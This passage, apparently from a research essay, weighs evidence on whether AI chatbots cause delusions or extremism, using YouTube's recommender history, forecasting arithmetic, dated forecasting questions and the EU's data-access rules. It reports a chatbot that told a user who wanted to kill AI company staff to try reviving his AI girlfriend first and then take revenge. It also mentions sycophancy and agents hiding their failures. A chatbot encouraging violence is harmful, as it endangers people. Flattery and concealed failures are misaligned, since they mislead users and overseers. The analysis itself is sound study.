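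One user in Moore and colleagues' logs believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge. His grievance grew out of his relationship with the chatbot itself, not from recruitment by a movement or ideology, which is what people feared from YouTube. Giving moderate answers about elections would not prevent a case like this.

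### How this compares with the record on YouTube

As with YouTube, the alarming stories came before the measurements, and serious cases seem to involve a small share of users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates count possible warning signs over a single week, so they are not comparable with the 0.6% of participants who did most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' study, although they are lower. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, none of which measured how often it happens. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented scenarios.

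Reverse causation is a problem in the records on both recommenders and AI assistants. A resentful man may seek out extremist channels, and a person who is becoming manic may stay up all night with a chatbot. In either case, heavy use would be an early symptom that could be mistaken for a cause.

Chat logs are much better evidence than viewing histories, because they contain both what the system offered and how the person responded. Researchers studying YouTube usually had only one of these. A chat log can show whether a user mentioned a delusion before the chatbot did, but not what the user was thinking before the conversation began.

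Outside researchers have to ask chatbot users for their conversations one by one, and the 19 people who agreed to share theirs are unlikely to be typical. Companies have the logs of people who were never harmed, which would provide the missing comparison group, but they don't have the medical records that would show who became ill. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare a group of patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated records of both would let them check whether symptoms came before or after heavy use.

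## Turning the evidence into forecasts that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Most of the claims made about recommenders in 2018 and 2019 had none of these. The table restates eight of those claims in a form that later evidence can confirm or contradict. The first six come from Tufekci.

| Claim, restated | Verdict | Evidence |
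|---|---|---|
| Following YouTube's suggestions leads to steadily more extreme videos | Failed from 2019 on, unknown before | Haroon and colleagues and Brown and colleagues found almost no such drift on average |
| YouTube offers extreme videos to people who watch mainstream ones | True, but rare | Chen and colleagues found that 1% of participants followed such an offer to a new extremist channel |
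| The suggestions lean right wherever a viewer starts | Mostly true in later US audits | Two audits found this pull, and its cause is unknown |
| Ranking by engagement favours inflammatory posts | True on Twitter | Milli and colleagues found more anger in the algorithmic feed |
| YouTube turns very large numbers of viewers into extremists | Probably failed for 2016 to 2018, unknown before | The regular far-right audience on desktop computers shrank slightly |
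| Viewers' tastes adjust until they want more extreme videos | Cannot be judged | None of the YouTube studies tracked viewers' beliefs through months of recommendations |
| YouTube steers people away from extremist videos (Ledwich and Zaitsev) | True for newcomers only | Over half of the suggestions beside extremist videos were for extremist or alternative ones |
| Recommenders learn to change users so that they click more (Russell) | Cannot be judged | Only simulations have shown this |

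How a forecasting question resolves can depend on the unit of measurement. In *Unbundling and Abundance*, Munger describes changing his mind about whether social media is an echo chamber. Earlier studies gave each news outlet a single political score and found that most people had fairly mixed diets. Two newer studies scored individual stories, and most of those mixed diets disappeared. The Wall Street Journal, for example, looks centrist as a whole, but some of its stories circulate only on the right and others only on the left. A question about echo chambers could therefore have resolved either way, depending on which score it used.

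PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts that in 2023, before there were any verified cases, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard warned that a chatbot that confirms far-fetched ideas could trigger psychosis in people prone to it. Cases have since appeared, but he gave no rate, so 50 patients would confirm his warning as well as 5 million would. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, read the news stories and expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but the wave never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

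### How much YouTube's record should count

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. Recommenders are an obvious class for assistants, since companies tune both on users' reactions. Another possible class comes from psychiatry. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares heavy chatbot use to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which someone with psychosis passes a delusion to an isolated person who lives with them. Separating the two usually cures the person who picked up the delusion. If the comparison holds, people whose delusions came mainly from a chatbot should recover soon after they stop using it, which is a more specific forecast than YouTube's record supports.

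The post also shows how comparing technologies by psychosis diagnoses can mislead. Psychiatrists do not diagnose a belief as a delusion if many people share it. If social media leads a thousand people to the same conspiracy theory, it therefore adds no cases of psychosis, while chatbots that lead a thousand people to a thousand different theories may add a thousand. Chatbots would look far worse even if both groups were equally mistaken.

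Some arithmetic shows how far the evidence on recommenders should move a forecast about assistants. Take two beliefs, with invented starting probabilities.

- General escalation: a year of ordinary use makes a typical user's politics clearly more extreme (30%).
- Rare severe harm: each year, assistants cause serious delusions in at least one user in 100,000 who would otherwise have stayed well (50%).

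If recommenders caused general escalation, studies would probably have found it. The chance of the mostly null results researchers got would be, say, 8% if recommenders caused it and 80% if they did not. For rare severe harm, the two chances are nearly equal, say 78% and 80%, because the studies were far too small to detect it.

The discount for differences in mechanism comes next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that assistants and recommenders work alike in the relevant way, so that what is true of one is true of the other. Otherwise, the record on recommenders tells us nothing about assistants. In that case, the chance of the null results is 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 80%, or 58.4%, whatever assistants do. The overall chances are then

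- if assistants escalate: 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 58.4% = 33.2%
- if they do not: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 58.4% = 69.2%

The ratio is 0.48. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by this gives 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

| Belief about assistants | Before | After, with a 50% chance that they work alike | After, if they certainly work alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| General escalation | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Rare severe harm | 50% | 49.7% | 49.4% |

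Someone who says that the YouTube scare was overblown, so the chatbot scare must be too, is treating the second row like the first.

Evidence on matching users' views carries over well to AI assistants. Evidence on escalation should be discounted more, because an assistant isn't limited to a catalogue of existing content.

Direct evidence should soon outweigh the analogy with recommenders. Suppose the chat logs and case reports are three times as likely to exist if assistants sometimes cause delusions as they are if people with delusions merely use assistants. The probability of rare severe harm then rises to about 75%, and it would be almost the same without the YouTube research.

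### A forecast as a chain

To estimate the size of a harm, a forecaster can multiply the number of people exposed by the share who are vulnerable, the share of those who are harmed but would not have been without the assistant, and the share of those cases that are severe.

The first two numbers are ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and OpenAI's 0.07% rate for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Multiplying them gives 840,000 people, although these people already seem unwell. Nobody has measured the third number, the share of these cases that ChatGPT caused, so the table shows results for three possible values, assuming that one case in ten is severe enough to need hospital care.

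| Causal share | People affected in a given week | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,400 | 840 |
| 10% | 84,000 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 420,000 | 42,000 |

The causal share matters most because it is the least certain. OpenAI knows its number of users fairly well. If only one flagged user in seven is actually ill, every figure in the table falls by a factor of seven, but raising the causal share from 1% to 50% multiplies the figures by 50. A better count of unwell users would therefore do little to narrow the forecast.

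The Vanderbilt records allow a rough guess at the causal share. Of the 45 patients who had used chatbots, three (7%) seemed to develop new symptoms because of them and another 18 seemed to get worse because of them, for a total of 47%. The causal share therefore depends heavily on whether it includes worsened illness. Both figures are probably too high for users in general, because clinicians are more likely to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to matter. The rating system also lacks clinical validation, as Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) points out.

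The chain also leaves out people whom an assistant keeps well, for instance by persuading them to see a doctor. If ChatGPT caused 84,000 of the cases in a given week and prevented 50,000 others, it would have added 34,000 cases on net. If it prevented 100,000, there would be 16,000 fewer cases than without it, but it would still have harmed 84,000 people.

A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total uncertain. That total equals the weekly figure if the same people show signs every week, and is 52 times as large if they are different people each week.

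Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. If each reader knows about 150 such people, that is one case per 8,000 people, which Alexander rounds to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he also asked how many people in the same groups were named Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the true rates.

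Of the 60 cases he could classify, 19 people were already psychotic, 19 had major risk factors, and 16 had become eccentric without seeming ill. Only six had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic, which gives his strict rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year. With just six cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000 because of sampling error alone. The strict rate also excludes every vulnerable person whose illness was triggered by a chatbot, so it isn't the rate at which chatbots cause psychosis.

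These rates can explain why Torous saw no wave. At 1 in 100,000, a hospital serving a million people would see ten new cases a year, fewer than one a month.

### Why these forecasts go out of date

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding from one period still holds in a later one. He argues that a lack of temporal validity is a large source of error when the subject changes quickly. Even the two newer studies that changed his mind about echo chambers use no data from after February 2021.

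A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, argues that Munger may be too pessimistic about research in practice. Munger aims his argument at analysts who refuse to make strong assumptions, but forecasters have to make some. They can at least prefer assumptions that are likely to stay true for longer. For example, people will probably still like flattery after any particular model's sycophancy score is out of date.

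Another problem with forecasting harm is that companies change their products once someone reports it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory replies to emotionally dependent users by about 80%, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It has since introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT detect risks that only become clear over time. According to OpenAI, users in internal tests of everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. If that holds up, the company gives up little by using this protection.

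A warning can therefore turn out wrong because people acted on it. YouTube's changes in 2019 may have made Tufekci's warning less accurate in this way, but we can't tell by how much.

Measurement methods also change. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones, so a fall from 0.07% to 0.04% might reflect healthier users or a stricter detector. A good forecasting question therefore specifies a fixed test that anyone can rerun.

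### Forecasts with conditions attached

Forecasters can deal with some of this by giving separate probabilities for different versions of the product. The probabilities below are for the event that, at the end of 2028, a leading assistant agrees with users' false claims more often than it does now, on the same test. They are judgements based on the evidence about assistants.

| If the company... | Probability | Main reason |
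|---|---|---|
| Trains on users' ratings without testing for sycophancy | 60% | This is roughly what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Adds a detailed profile of the user to every conversation | 40% | Profiles raised agreement in most models, though barely in some |
| Earns most of its revenue from advertising | 35% | Ads reward longer use, but nobody has shown that flattery keeps people chatting |
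| Mainly sells agents that act for the user | 15% | Users can often check an agent's work |

Agents need a separate forecast about whether they hide their failures, since a low rate of flattery would not rule that out.

To get a single probability, a forecaster weights each conditional probability by how likely its condition is. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the company trains on ratings without testing for sycophancy. If the chance of more agreement is 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, the overall probability is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%. If the company then announces that it has stopped using ratings, the forecaster can switch to 20%.

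These conditions do not isolate causes. For example, a company that turns to advertising may be short of money, and might have trained its model to please people even without ads.

The Forecasting Research Institute already asks for conditional forecasts in its monthly survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

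### Questions with dates and criteria

The survey also includes a forecast relevant to the first number in the chain. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in 2025 the median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% to do so by 2040. The published highlights on harm are about much larger events. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Fifty separate suicides over a year, each after conversations with a chatbot, would probably not count as one event.

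The Forecasting Research Institute's experience shows how much the wording of a question matters. One of its surveys asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. According to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also revised a report after readers objected that it had presented predictions about other people's judgements as probabilities of the event itself.

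The six questions below cover different parts of the problem. Each ends with a starting estimate.

1. Will at least 35% of American adults who use the internet use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes in 2028? The source is a repeat of the survey in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which put the figure at 27% in May 2026. The question is void if the centre changes the wording or does not repeat the survey. (60%)
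2. By 31 December 2028, will a repeat of Burn-Murdoch's test find that at least half of the chatbots give hardline users more extreme answers than in March 2026? The repeat must use the same questions and simulated users, and the free version of each chatbot. Yes would favour Brady and Finkel's expectations over his. The question is void if nobody repeats the test. (25%)
3. By 31 December 2028, will a preregistered experiment find that at least four weeks with an ordinary commercial assistant makes people's political views more extreme than no assistant does? It must have at least 2,000 people per group and report a statistically significant effect of at least 0.1 standard deviations. (4%)
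4. By 31 December 2028, will anyone publish an experiment that randomly switched an assistant's memory on or off for at least three months and measured users' beliefs or mental health? (20%)
5. By 31 December 2029, will a peer-reviewed study that matches dated chat logs to medical records report that heavy chatbot use came before the first psychotic symptoms in most of its patients? (20%)
6. By 31 December 2027, will a research team confirm publicly that it has received non-public data on ChatGPT conversations under the EU's Digital Services Act? Data on web searches alone does not count. (15%)

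The estimate for the third question is low partly because such an experiment may never happen. If it doesn't, a "no" would be weak evidence that assistants are harmless, so forecasters should also ask whether anyone will publish results from an experiment of that size.

Some questions are easy to resolve but reveal little about the harm. A California court has coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. Anyone could check whether a jury finds the company liable by a given date. But the answer would depend on the law and the particular plaintiffs, and the cases may settle first.

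The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Six questions are too few to separate skill from luck, especially for unlikely events. Forecasts of 1% and 5% score almost the same when the event does not happen, and it takes about a hundred similar questions to tell which is closer, by seeing whether one event occurs or five.

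### The data that would settle them

A company could learn most about slow effects from a long-term holdout, a small random group of users who do not get a new feature for a year or more. Twitter did this when it kept some users on a chronological feed. A holdout of one in a thousand ChatGPT users would include 1.2 million people, enough to study some rare harms. But the company could not ethically withhold a feature it knows protects people, and some people in the holdout would use a rival's chatbot instead.

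Memory is a good candidate for such a test. Outside researchers can't control the setting, but they can ask a random half of their participants to switch it off and then compare the two halves. They need to choose that half at random because people who turn memory off on their own may already be more cautious than everyone else. If only 30% of those asked comply, the average difference shrinks to 30% of the true effect, and the experiment needs about 11 times as many people as it would with full compliance.

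Releasing a feature country by country could reveal its effects on a whole society. If hospital admissions for psychosis rise from 20 to 23 per 100,000 in countries with the feature and from 20 to 22 in countries without it, the estimated effect is 1 per 100,000, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Rare harms would be hard to detect this way. In a country of 50 million where half the people use the assistant, one extra case per 100,000 users is 250 cases a year. If 12,500 people there have a first episode of psychosis in an ordinary year, the extra cases are a 2% rise, which a change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily hide.

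Outsiders may get some of the companies' data through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. These include giving vetted researchers access to internal data and undergoing annual audits by auditors that OpenAI chooses (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

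It is unclear whether the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as an assistant. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part that retrieves information but not the conversational part. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and lists users' mental well-being among the risks that designated services must assess. It also claims the power to investigate related systems.

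In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. But they also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging, a less encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to study private chats.

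Vetted researchers can request non-public data under Article 40(4) of the law if their work helps detect systemic risks or judge whether a company's remedies are adequate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can use Article 40(12), but it covers only publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

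Neither article lets researchers order a company to run an experiment, but they could request the results of tests OpenAI has already run, such as a comparison of users with and without memory. OpenAI could reply that those results concern the chat function and fall outside the designation. The Commission would then have to decide whether the law covers conversations.
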